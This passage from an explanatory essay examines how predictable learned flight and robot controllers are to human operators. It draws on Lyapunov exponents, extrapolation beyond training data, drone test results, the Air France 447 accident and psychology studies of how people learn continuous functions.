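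Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested their smoothing on a real four-legged robot in ten trials of six walking commands. It reduced joint speeds, torques and mechanical work. The robot followed commands less accurately with smoothing earlier in training, but about as accurately by the end. When they removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell over without smoothing but kept walking with it. But in a simulated task where the goal was to run as fast as possible, stronger smoothing steadily reduced performance.

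These studies measured how the machines behaved but didn't ask people to predict it. They make it plausible that an operator would find a smoothed policy easier to anticipate, especially where jitter would otherwise affect the path or knock the robot over. They don't provide a value of L that an operator could rely on in a particular situation.

### A gentle policy on an unstable aircraft

A smooth policy limits how much the next action can change when its input changes slightly. To forecast the path a minute ahead, the pilot also needs to know how the aircraft will respond to that action, what the policy will do next, and so on around the closed loop. Small differences can shrink or grow over that minute.

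Suppose an aircraft is unstable in pitch, as some fighters are by design, so that without control any error in the nose angle grows by half every second. Each second, the policy takes off k times the present error:

next error = (1.5 − k) × present error

The policy's Lipschitz constant is k. With k at 0.3 the policy is very smooth, but the error grows by a fifth every second, so a difference of 0.1 degrees becomes 3.8 degrees after 20 seconds. With k at 1.2 the policy is four times as steep, and the error shrinks to less than a third of its size every second. With k at 2.7 the policy overcorrects, and the error changes sign every second while growing by a fifth. The error dies out only when k is between 0.5 and 2.5, so the policy can be too smooth as well as too steep.

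The simplified level-off is a favourable case, in which small differences shrink. Suppose two aircraft are 100 feet apart in height and both are in altitude capture, with a time constant of one minute. The gap falls to 37 feet after a minute and 5 feet after three, because both are settling into level flight at 27,000 feet. Engineers call a state like this asymptotically stable. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines this to mean that paths starting close enough to the state stay near it and approach it over time. The definition doesn't cover paths that start farther away, so a controller that levels off correctly from 26,000 feet may do something else from a steep dive.

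### The Lyapunov exponent and the forecast span

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast small differences grow or shrink. If two copies of the same system start a tiny distance δ apart, then after a time t the distance is about

δ × e^(λt)

More precisely, λ is the long-run value of (1/t) × ln(distance at time t / distance at the start), for a starting distance close to zero. In the level-off, λ is −1 per minute. Two aircraft climbing at the same rate in vertical speed mode keep the same gap, so the growth rate is zero during the climb. If λ is positive, small differences grow exponentially.

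A positive λ limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Let δ now be the forecaster's uncertainty about the present state, and let Δ be the largest error she can accept. The forecast is good until δ × e^(λt) reaches Δ, which gives a span of

t ≈ ln(Δ/δ) / λ

Suppose λ is 0.1 per second, the pilot knows the aircraft's height to within 1 foot, and an error of 100 feet would matter to her. Her forecast stays useful for ln(100) / 0.1, or about 46 seconds. An altimeter ten times as accurate would extend this only to 69 seconds, because each tenfold improvement adds 23 seconds. Halving λ would double it to 92 seconds. So when λ is positive, making errors grow more slowly in the closed loop helps much more than improving the instruments.

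According to *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026), forecasts become effectively meaningless beyond the Lyapunov time, 1/λ. This is a rule of thumb, since an error grows only 2.7-fold in that time. In the example, the Lyapunov time is 10 seconds, but the pilot's forecast lasts more than four times as long because she can accept an error much larger than her initial uncertainty.

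When λ is negative, there is no such limit. If the pilot in the level-off misjudges the present height by 100 feet, their prediction of the height five minutes later will still be almost exactly right.

### Seven simulated tasks

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for policies trained with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated tasks. Three were simple: moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. In the other four, a two-legged body had to stand, walk or run, or a cheetah-like body had to run.

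Young and Pugeault trained each algorithm three times on each task. Then they started the system in 20 states, shifted each by 10⁻⁴ and followed the shifted and unshifted copies for 1,000 control steps. Every ten steps they rescaled the gap between the copies to keep it small enough to measure. The simulations had no randomness, so any growth in the gap came from the initial shift.

In the simple tasks, the exponents for SAC and TD3 were negative. The shifted system returned to the same path, as expected when the reward favours keeping the system in one place. The Dreamer V3 policies had small positive exponents on the same tasks. They earned nearly as much reward, but the system kept circling within a good region instead of settling at one point. In the walking, standing and running tasks, all three algorithms produced positive exponents.

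The paths diverged, but the body stayed within a limited range of postures. The sum of all the exponents, one for each direction in which two states can differ, was negative in these tasks, which means that the system stretches differences in some directions and shrinks them more strongly in others. Systems like this are called chaotic. Where the body will be within its range at a given step depends on details too small to measure. In one example from Young and Pugeault, changing the starting angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different path after about 50 steps.

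It is usually safe to predict that the body will keep walking, since the Dreamer V3 walker earned 949 of a possible 1,000 points on average. Predicting whether the left foot will be forward at step 200 is practically impossible. Even the prediction that the body will keep walking isn't always safe. A SAC walker that did well on average lost a large part of its total reward after some tiny shifts in its starting state, and almost none after others.

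Young and Pugeault then tried to lower the exponents. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on imagined sequences drawn from it. Young and Pugeault had the model produce three continuations from each starting point and added the spread between them to the penalty, so that training favoured actions that kept the continuations close together.

The table shows the exponents and rewards before and after this change. It also shows the forecast span when the initial state is known to within 10⁻⁴ and the forecast error must stay below 0.1. The spans are calculated from the formula above, assuming that the exponents are per control step, which fits the 50-step example.

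| Task | Exponent before → after | Forecast span in steps | Reward before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 0.033 → −0.028 | 212 → no limit | 870 → 881 |
| Pole balancing | 0.025 → 0.023 | 277 → 299 | 979 → 971 |
| Pole swing-up | 0.015 → 0.024 | 464 → 294 | 781 → 866 |
| Standing | 0.169 → 0.065 | 41 → 106 | 973 → 962 |
| Walking | 0.161 → 0.141 | 43 → 49 | 949 → 951 |
| Two-legged running | 0.135 → 0.111 | 51 → 62 | 646 → 698 |
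| Cheetah running | 0.034 → 0.028 | 205 → 244 | 738 → 675 |

The remedy helped a lot with standing but only slightly with walking. The exponent for the swing-up task rose, and the cheetah lost 8% of its reward. When Young and Pugeault added noise to the observations, the changed policies did better than the original ones in four of six tasks and about as well in the other two.

A person's forecast would last for a much shorter span than those in the table. Someone watching the original walker might judge its posture to within 0.01, in which case a forecast with the same tolerance of 0.1 would last about 14 steps.

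Later work has had more success. *GIFT* (2026), which adjusts policies after their main training, reports exponents about a tenth as large for policies from SAC and PPO, another common algorithm. By the formula, this makes the forecast span about ten times as long. In one test with a simulated humanoid controlled by SAC, paths whose starting states differed by 10⁻⁴ stayed close together only after the adjustment.

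Some designers guarantee stability in advance. *React to Surprises* (2025) restricts training to policies that keep the closed loop stable, so training can't produce an unstable one whatever settings the engineers choose. Ordinary networks did not reliably learn to stabilise the same system. The value of such a guarantee in flight would depend on how well the designer's assumptions about the vehicle fit the real aircraft.

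### Whether an aircraft would behave like the walkers

Young and Pugeault conclude that the neural networks affect the stability of these systems, because the exponents were zero when a controller did nothing. That comparison is weak because a two-legged body with no control falls down, and a body lying on the floor is easy to forecast. A conventional controller that could walk would have been a better baseline. Without one, the results don't show how much of the chaos comes from learning and how much from walking itself, in which a small difference in timing changes when a foot strikes the ground and what happens next.

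A level-off is more like the simple tasks, because the goal is a fixed altitude, the reward would favour staying there, and nothing strikes the ground. Two of the three algorithms had negative exponents in such tasks, so a learned level-off would probably bring nearby paths together, as the simplified capture law does. This may not hold for every algorithm, because Dreamer V3 was the exception, and a learned autopilot that wandered within 50 feet of its altitude would still earn a high reward.

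Flight-control researchers have tested convergence differently, using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should keep falling as the vehicle approaches its target. For the level-off, this could be the square of the remaining height, which falls from 1,000,000 with 1,000 feet to go to about 135,000 a minute later. *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2025) simulates a controller that learns in flight, tracks whether a Lyapunov function of the errors in angle of attack and pitch rate falls, and uses the result to guide training. If the function keeps falling, the vehicle ends up close to its target from any nearby start, which is most of what a pilot needs to forecast. But the study doesn't estimate exponents, so its results can't be compared directly with those for the walkers.

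Li and van Kampen's tests with altered aerodynamics give another hint. With the moderate penalty, the average error in angle of attack typically varied by only about 0.02 degrees between the seven scenarios. The controller followed nearly the same path, even though changing the vehicle is a harsher test than shifting its starting state by 10⁻⁴.

In manoeuvring flight, by contrast, small differences may well grow. In a dogfight or a missile evasion there is no fixed altitude to return to, and the other aircraft or the missile reacts to each move. Pilots can partly compensate by checking their instruments often. A pilot who checks every five seconds restarts her forecast each time, and a positive exponent hurts her only if the uncertainty exceeds her tolerance before she can notice a problem and act. With λ at 0.1 per second, an initial uncertainty of 10 feet and a tolerance of 100 feet, she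 has 23 seconds, which is enough for many corrections. With λ at 1 per second, she would have 2.3 seconds.

The Have Remy engineers could estimate this figure for their evasion agents before a flight by running the same missile encounter twice in the simulator, with the aircraft's starting speed changed by a fraction of a knot, and measuring how quickly the two paths separate.

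## Behaviour near the edge of the training data

Running a missile encounter twice in a simulator shows how fast small differences grow, but only in encounters the simulator can produce. Real flights sometimes go beyond those, because the wind is stronger than in any recording or a sensor fails in a way nobody simulated. The edge of the training data is where situations stop resembling those the engineers trained the policy on. A policy can be smooth, stable and easy to forecast up to that edge and still behave strangely beyond it.

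Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its actions in situations that come up during training. The network still returns an action in other situations, but training gives it no information about which action is right there. The outermost linear regions of a ReLU network extend without limit, so the rule that applies at the edge of the data continues to apply however far the input moves. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with networks trained on the curve x² for x between −3 and 3. The curve's slope near 3 is about 6, so beyond 3 the output of a ReLU network is roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6, the network's output is about 27, while the true value is 36.

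The output of a ReLU network becomes nearly linear almost as soon as its inputs leave the training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fitted straight lines to the outputs of ReLU networks outside that range, and the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

### A crosswind beyond the trained range

An aircraft landing in a crosswind has to point its nose into the wind to stay lined up with the runway. The angle depends on the crosswind and the airspeed:

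sin(angle) = crosswind / airspeed

An aircraft flying at 140 knots must point 8.2 degrees into a 20-knot crosswind to stay on course. Suppose engineers train two ReLU networks to calculate this angle from the crosswind, using approaches with crosswinds of up to 20 knots. Network A follows the true curve closely, and its last linear rule adds 0.41 degrees per knot, which is the true slope at 20 knots. Network B follows the curve just as closely up to 18 knots, but its last linear rule adds only 0.31 degrees per knot.

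| Crosswind | Correct angle | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 4.1° | 4.1° | 4.1° |
| 20 knots | 8.2° | 8.2° | 8.0° |
| 30 knots | 12.4° | 12.3° | 11.1° |
| 40 knots | 16.6° | 16.5° | 14.2° |

Within the trained range, the networks differ by at most 0.2 degrees, and a pilot could fly with either for years without telling them apart. At 40 knots, network B is 2.4 degrees short, and the aircraft would drift sideways at about 9.5 feet per second if nothing corrected the error. A real policy would also use the distance from the centreline to steer back, but an unusually large distance may lie outside the training data too.

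Network A does well because the curve is nearly straight. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate linear relationships well if the training data cover every direction in the input space. The networks extrapolated them badly when one input had stayed constant throughout training. So engineers who recorded every approach at 140 knots would have little reason to trust either network at 160 knots.

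The force of the wind on a hovering drone is harder to extrapolate, because it grows with the square of the wind speed. Suppose a network learns this force for winds up to w₀ and then continues in a straight line. In a stronger wind w, its output falls short of the force needed by the fraction

shortfall = (1 − w₀/w)²

For a controller trained in winds of up to 12 metres per second (w₀), the shortfall is 4% at 15 metres per second, 25% at 24 and 64% at 60. Someone who knew w₀ and the shape of the curve could forecast the error quite well, but an operator is unlikely to know either.

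Other networks behave differently outside their training data. In the x² example, a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although its training outputs never exceeded 9. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), the outputs of many networks drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, often close to the best single prediction for all inputs. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference from the straight-line result to the type of network. The drift appears with high-dimensional inputs such as images, and in networks that keep their internal values within bounds, while a network with few inputs and an unbounded numerical output tends to continue in a straight line. Many flight policies have only about two dozen inputs, so they are closer to the straight-line case,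 at least until a control surface or motor reaches its limit.

Both kinds of departure are gradual. The commanded angle changes as gently between 20 and 21 knots as between 19 and 20, so a pilot watching the aircraft sees no sign that it has crossed the edge of the training data.

### Drones outside their training

The largest measured failures come from drone racing. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained small ReLU networks to fly a figure-eight track with seven gates. They trained some networks on only one of two drones, which had 3-inch and 5-inch propellers, and varied that drone's measured thrust, drag and handling by up to 30%. In 1,000 simulated flights each, these networks crashed at most 2% of the time on their own drone and at least 99.8% of the time on the other. The larger drone's thrust coefficient is about 90% higher than the smaller one's,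 so even the widest variation didn't cover both drones. A network trained on ranges that included both crashed 5.4% of the time on the small drone and 1.2% on the large one, but flew more slowly.

Real flights showed that the edge can be much closer than that. A network trained on the 3-inch drone's measured parameters, with no variation, passed 46 gates in a simulated 12-second flight but only 5, 5 and 7 on the real drone. Because the simulator used measurements from that same drone, the drop came from something the measurements had missed. A network trained with 10% variation passed 38 or 39 gates on the real drone. An operator who had studied the unvaried policy only in the simulator would have had an accurate mental model of how it flew there, but that model would not have matched the real drone.

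A learned controller's performance can depend as much on familiar surroundings as on the vehicle. In *Flying on Imagination* (2026), a drone policy trained on a single fixed arrangement of obstacles crashed in 0.5% of simulated flights through that arrangement, but in 44.5% when the researchers placed ten blocks at random.

The results for wind are milder. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Al Tasim and Sun, 2026) added a learned correction to a conventional controller and trained it in simulated winds of 3 to 12 metres per second. At 12, the drone was on average 1.03 metres off its path. In winds of 13 to 15, the average rose only to 1.30 metres, with a worst flight of 3.8. The conventional controller alone went from 2.74 to 5.19 metres, with a worst flight of 47. So the controller with the learned correction was more predictable outside the training range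 than the conventional one. But the test winds were at most a quarter stronger than the strongest training wind, where the square-law shortfall is about 4%, and the simulator capped the wind at 20 metres per second, which cut off the strongest gusts.

Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, trained policies to hover a 0.83-kilogram racing drone in simulation. Those trained only in still air crashed in 6% of calm flights and in 6–10% of flights in a wind of 8 metres per second. With 50 flights per condition, that is a difference of at most two crashes. On a 27-gram drone in the same wind, crash rates ranged from 36% to 58%, and the policies trained in still air had the lowest. The wind accelerates the small drone sideways at about 8 metres per second squared, nearly as much as gravity would, and the racing drone at only about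 0.5. Crash rates depended on how hard the wind pushed the vehicle, and including wind in the training data made little difference.

One set of real flights is better evidence than a crash rate of whether an onlooker could have foreseen what a drone would do. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small aircraft that learned in simulation to fly at a target while keeping it in its camera's view. Each simulated engagement ended when the aircraft reached the target, so training never covered what came next. In real flight the engineers used a virtual target, which the aircraft flew straight through. In several engagements it then manoeuvred aggressively to bring the target back into view. The manoeuvre makes sense as a continuation of what the policy had learned to do. An engineer who knew how the simulation ended might have predicted it, but an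 observer who had watched only simulated engagements would have seen nothing after the moment of contact.

Some policies cope with conditions far outside their training. The policy in *RAPTOR* (2025) flew a real drone with four different propellers, although every drone in its training had matching ones. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a drone that followed its path in winds of up to 10 metres per second, five times the strongest in training. Drag grows with the square of wind speed, so a network that extended its response in a straight line from the strongest training wind would have supplied about a third of the force needed. The controller's adaptation module, which responds to disturbances during flight, probably made up much of the difference.

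Nearly all of this evidence comes from small drones, and the researchers chose which conditions to test. One policy coped with wind five times as strong as in its training, and another failed on the drone its engineers had measured. An operator can't tell how much a controller's behaviour will change just from how far the conditions are from its training data.

### Edges that designers write down

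Designers of conventional automation usually know where it stops working because they set the limits themselves. A pilot can learn the maximum crosswind for an automatic landing from a manual before flying, and an autopilot that loses the data it needs can disconnect with a warning.

Engineers could publish the trained range of a learned policy in the same way, one input at a time. But the data may include strong crosswinds and heavy aircraft without including a heavy aircraft in a strong crosswind. If a policy has ten independent inputs and each is within its usual band 95% of the time, all ten are within their bands at once only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Most of the unusual combinations will be harmless, but a list of ten ranges doesn't show which ones aren't.

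Conventional controllers can also have undocumented limits. Huang tested one that shipped with its gains tuned for the 27-gram drone. He moved it to the racing drone and updated the physical constants but kept the gains. It never crashed in calm air, so those flights would not have warned an operator, but it crashed in every flight with wind, usually about a fifth of a second after the start. A different conventional controller, with gains tuned for the racing drone, never crashed in any wind, so the failure came from the transfer. Anyone who thinks to check can read the gains and see which drone they were meant for, which makes this kind of limit easier to find than one spread across thousands of weights.

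### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, describes how the aircraft reached a limit of its automation that the designers had foreseen. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed from normal law to alternate law. A control law is the rule that converts the pilot's stick inputs into movements of the control surfaces, so it is a mode by the definition used here. In alternate law, the computers no longer prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, which means raising the nose so far that the wings lose much of their lift.

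The system signalled these changes with an alarm and cockpit display messages. Within about a dozen seconds, the pilot not flying said that they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law. The pilot flying nevertheless pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot referred to it, and the crew never identified the stall. The ice disturbed the recorded airspeeds for less than a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

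At least one of the crew knew the name of the new law, but they still did not act on what it implied. The BEA found that they had not been trained in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The written limit was little help to them because they had never practised crossing it.

The stall warning stops when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, because the computers then treat the measurements of the wing's angle to the air as invalid. This happened while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The flight director's steering cues also disappeared and came back several times, and the BEA thought they may have led the crew to believe that their nose-up inputs were correct.

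### What an unannounced edge would add

Suppose a learned policy had been flying that aircraft, with nothing to check its inputs. The captain's airspeed reading fell from about 275 knots to 60. If the policy's pitch command could change by up to 0.05 degrees per knot, as in the earlier smoothness example, that 215-knot drop could move the command by almost 11 degrees. The direction would depend on how the weights happened to respond to a reading absent from the training data. The policy would have kept flying, so the pilots would have heard no alarm. They would probably have noticed only when the nose moved, and would have had to work out that the automation was at fault before deciding what to do.

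When a learned controller leaves its training data without warning, operators therefore have less time to respond and no evidence that anything has changed. The Air France crew had that evidence and, for about the first half-minute, an aircraft that could still have flown on safely with a steady nose and steady thrust. But a learned controller trained on data that included blocked probes might have held the nose and thrust steady until the readings came back, without suddenly handing control to a startled crew.

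Designers can try to detect when a controller reaches the edge of its training data and signal this to the operator. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes a drone controller that keeps updating a few numbers representing the current disturbance. The controller has no provision for values outside the trained range, but the paper suggests adding a detector that uses the same numbers. Such a detector would need a threshold, and crossing it would put the system into a named state that a display could show.

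It is difficult to decide what the detector should measure. A common choice is how far the input lies from the training data. In the crosswind example, that would raise the same alarm for network B as for network A, which is almost exactly right at 40 knots. Another choice is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Rocha and colleagues tested both methods on a mathematical curve whose rule determines the answer at many distant points. The distance measures rated those points as the most uncertain, while the groups of networks were confidently wrong about them. In an aircraft, errors like these would mean false alarms from a distance-based detector and missed warnings from one based on disagreement. This was a single artificial test, and an aircraft's inputs may be less difficult.

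### Learning where a machine fails

Without a written limit, operators have to learn from experience where the automation fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how well people learn what they call a system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong.

Their participants played an online game about checking objects on an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Participants could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. They had no way to judge defects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. With these payoffs, accepting makes money on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time.

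Marvin's errors followed a hidden rule about visible features such as colour, shape and size. For example, it might be wrong about every small circle. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove those who weren't trying, so the averages may overstate people's ability to learn.

Most participants improved with practice. One, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first decided that small red circles were the problem. Then she lost money on small blue ones, learned to avoid those, and lost money on another small red one. After about 45 objects she worked out that colour didn't matter, and she played almost perfectly from then on.

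Scores were higher when the boundary followed a simple rule with one part, such as "red and square", than when it followed a rule with two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores also tended to fall as the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to eliminate.

Noise in the boundary mattered a great deal. The table gives the four versions that Bansal and colleagues compared, with the average value of accepting a recommendation worked out from the payments:

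| Errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on other objects | Value of accepting when the rule fits | Value of accepting otherwise | Correct choices over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

The best strategy is the same in every row: compute when the object fits the rule and accept when it doesn't. People barely learned this when errors occurred on both sides of the boundary. The payments may partly explain this, since accepting was worth only a cent on average in that condition, so someone who always pressed "compute" lost very little. About 15% of even a perfect player's choices would have turned out wrong, but 50% is still far below what people could have achieved by following the rule.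 When errors occurred only on one side, more noise still made people slower to trust Marvin, and in the 70% version fewer than half of them accepted its advice in many rounds where it was right.

A limit written in a manual resembles the simple, clean boundary, but a learned policy's boundary could be of either kind. The racing networks had a very clean one, since they almost never crashed on their own drone and almost always crashed on the other. Huang's policies trained in still air are closer to the bottom row of the table, because they crashed about as often in calm as in wind. The simulated walker is also closer to that row, because its reward depended on tiny shifts in its starting state.

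The game was also much easier than flying. The relevant features were all on the screen and took only a few values, while the edge of a policy's training data may depend on a weight estimate that the pilot can't see. Participants had time to think and learned after every object whether Marvin had been right. They only had to predict whether Marvin would be wrong, whereas a pilot needs to know what the aircraft will do when the policy is wrong, which could be anything from a slightly shallow angle to a violent turn.

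Pilots would also see errors far less often. If a policy reaches the edge of its training data once in 2,000 flights on average, a pilot who flies 400 times a year has about a 37% chance of not seeing it happen in five years. The participant with the small circles needed several mistakes to find a rule with two features, but this pilot may have seen only one example, or none, after five years.

Little research has followed up on how the pattern of errors affects people's mental models. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that little earlier work has compared different patterns of AI errors. Another recent experiment, *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), is closer to flying. It studies how an imperfect aid's bias towards one kind of error affects trust in a simulated drone collision-avoidance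 task. The claim that people learn simple, clean boundaries best still rests mainly on the 2019 game.

### Edge and interior

Well inside the training data, experience helps with both kinds of automation, and a pilot used to a smooth, stable policy may forecast as well as one who knows the modes. That experience helps much less at the edge, because networks A and B would have seemed identical to her until then. A pilot of conventional automation, by contrast, can learn its limits without ever reaching them. For a supervised level-off or cruise, the difference between the two kinds of automation therefore matters more at the edge. In a dogfight, behaviour well inside the training data can be just as hard to forecast.

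Conventional automation has an advantage at the edge only if its designers have listed the limits and airlines have trained crews to deal with them. The Air France 447 crew lacked adequate training, and the transferred drone controller failed because nobody had listed the limit. Engineers can do some of this preparation for a learned policy by searching the simulator for conditions in which its behaviour changes, then letting pilots fly in them. They can't guarantee that the search found every such condition, whereas a model checker can give that guarantee for mode logic small enough to check exhaustively.

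## The informal categories people invent for continuous behaviour

Operators generalise across flights by inventing informal categories, which are labels for kinds of behaviour the designer never defined. A crew that has flown with a learned autopilot for a few months might tell a new colleague that it is lazy in turns and gentle on the way down. If pilots can draw up a good list of these categories, the lack of official modes matters less. How good the list can be depends on how people generalise from examples, which psychologists have studied with much simpler material than aircraft.

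### Straight lines from examples

Function learning is learning from examples how one continuous quantity depends on another. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *A rational model of function learning*, give the example of a rental car driver learning how hard to press the accelerator for a given acceleration. In the laboratory, participants typically see one bar, set the length of a second, and then see its correct length. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, trained people on bars whose lengths followed a linear, exponential or quadratic relation, then tested them on lengths outside the training range.

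According to the review by Lucas and colleagues, people learn straight relations more easily than curved ones and rising relations more easily than falling ones, and they find relations that change direction especially hard. When they predict beyond the examples they have seen, they tend to continue in a straight line, preferably one that rises from zero. After training on a quadratic curve, people's average predictions fell between the true curve and a straight line through the nearest examples. Individuals differ considerably, and some follow the curve closely.

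Byun, in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that people relied on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the trained relation very well. A pilot experienced with conventional automation might therefore forecast a learned policy accurately in ordinary weather. But she might forecast what her old autopilot would have done when the crosswind is stronger than any she has flown the policy in.

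The preference for rising lines is strongest when people learn from one another. In an experiment that Lucas and colleagues review, 288 students sat in chains of nine. The first student in each chain saw 50 pairs of bars that followed a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or no pattern, and then answered 50 questions without feedback. Those answers became the second student's examples, and so on down the chain. Across all four starting conditions, 28 of the 32 chains ended on a rising straight line. Three settled on a falling line and one never settled.

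Crews also pass on what they know about automation, so a description of a learned policy could drift in the same way, towards "the more of this, the more of that". The drift should be weaker in an airline because pilots also see the aircraft, whereas the students never saw the original relation again.

The habit of extrapolating in a straight line works well for some learned policies. A pilot who has watched either of the two crosswind networks from the discussion of the edge of the training data, in crosswinds of up to 20 knots, has seen an almost ideal straight line, rising from zero at about 0.41 degrees per knot. If she extends it to 40 knots, she forecasts 16.4 degrees. Network A gives 16.5, so her forecast is nearly perfect. Network B gives 14.2, which is 2.2 degrees below her forecast, because it departs from the trend she saw in lighter winds.

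All these experiments used a single input, but a flight policy may have two dozen. Harris and Minda (2005) wrote in *Function Learning with an Ensemble of Linear Experts and Off-The-Shelf Category-Learning Models* that researchers had not yet carefully investigated how people learn functions of two or more continuous variables.

### One fire, two forecasts

People sometimes handle a complicated relation by dividing it into simpler pieces and labelling each one. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked expert firefighters to predict the spread of bush fires. Fire tends to spread with the wind and uphill, so the two effects oppose each other when the wind blows downhill. The experts were usually accurate but made large errors in these cases.

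In a second study, Lewandowsky and Kirsner gave experts identical fires, with the same wind and slope, under different descriptions. They described a fire either as a back-burn, which firefighters light in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel, or as a fire to be brought under control. Experts expected the back-burn to climb the hill against the wind and the other fire to run down it. Novices' forecasts did not depend on the description.

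Calling a fire a back-burn doesn't change how it spreads, but the experts had a reason for using the label. Firefighters light back-burns only in light winds, when the slope usually determines the fire's direction, and most fires they fight occur in stronger winds. The label therefore indicated a range of wind speeds, and it was reliable as long as the wind stayed in that range.

Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang (2002) then ran four experiments to see whether ordinary people would pick up the same habit from scratch. In the main task, participants learned how fast a fire spreads on a slope as the downhill wind rises. The speed first falls, because the wind holds back a fire that is climbing, and then rises once the wind is strong enough to drive the fire down. In a made-up version, with wind in kilometres per hour and fire speed in metres per minute,

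speed = 10 + (wind − 10)² / 5

Most examples from the falling half carried the label "back-burn", and most from the rising half carried "to be controlled". Both halves covered the same speeds, so the label didn't predict the speed, only which half an example probably came from. On the test, people's forecasts followed the label, and the forecasts under each label resembled those of people who had trained only on the matching half.

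In the made-up version, someone who has fitted a straight line to each half forecasts a speed of 30 − 2 × wind for a back-burn and 2 × wind − 10 for a fire to be controlled. At a wind of 14, these forecasts are 2 and 18, while the true speed is 13.2.

Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke turned this into a model called POLE in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004). POLE contains a large stock of straight lines and learns which lines work best for which inputs. For each question it picks a line with some probability and reads the answer off it. If people worked this way, their answers to a repeated question would fall into separate clusters, and Kalish and colleagues found this pattern in three experiments. According to Lucas and colleagues, people in those experiments behaved as if several lines overlapped, even when there was no label and a single curve would have fitted the examples.

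Because of these clusters, averaging a pilot's forecasts can overstate how well she anticipates. If she forecasts 2 half the time and 18 the other half, her average is 10, which is closer to the true value of 13.2 than either forecast.

Other psychologists have narrowed the model's claims. In *Using knowledge partitioning to investigate the psychological plausibility of mixtures of experts*, Proulx, Hélie and colleagues (2007) repeated the firefighting task but added irrelevant information to the display, and a smaller proportion of people split the relation. Some of those who split it used curved pieces. With more training sessions, the split into straight lines disappeared, and the remaining curved pieces seemed to reflect people's difficulty in locating the bottom of the U. Harris and Minda thought POLE had significant flaws but kept its central idea that a person chooses among simple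 lines. They used established models of how people categorise things to rebuild the choosing mechanism.

People also don't divide continuous behaviour into categories consistently. In *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, Yang and Lee had participants forecast the position of a target that moved along a wave while a cue changed with it. Some came to rely on the cue and others on the wave, and individuals varied in their use of the cue from one test phase to the next.

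Some people sort continuous behaviour into informal categories, but the habit weakens with practice. Pilots, however, get little practice in the rare conditions where a category might fail.

Splitting behaviour into separate rules can also be correct. Lucas and colleagues give the example of hybrid cars that respond differently to the accelerator depending on whether the combustion engine is running. A driver who has a rule for each case understands such a car better than one who averages the two. Even if a learned policy consists of hundreds of linear rules, a person's division of it into two or three pieces could be useful if the boundaries fall roughly where the vehicle's behaviour changes, unlike the firefighters' boundary, which fell where the vocabulary changed.

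### Pilots shorten the mode logic too

The same thing happens to automation whose designers did write down the categories. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) wrote out 44 rules for entering and leaving four vertical modes of the Boeing 737, then asked which parts of these rules pilots would forget.

His main answer was that pilots drop conditions that are almost always true. To level off at the present altitude, the pilot presses the altitude hold switch. But if the aircraft is following the glideslope, the switch does nothing until the pilot disconnects the autopilot and turns off both flight directors. Few pilots need to level off during a final approach, so most remember a shorter rule, that pressing the switch levels off the aircraft. Javaux reports that when air traffic control does ask a pilot to level off then, the pilot pushes the switch repeatedly without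 success.

If a pilot uses the switch 1,000 times and the glideslope is engaged on two of those times, the short rule is right 99.8% of the time. It is a good rule by ordinary standards, and the pilot will almost never see it fail.

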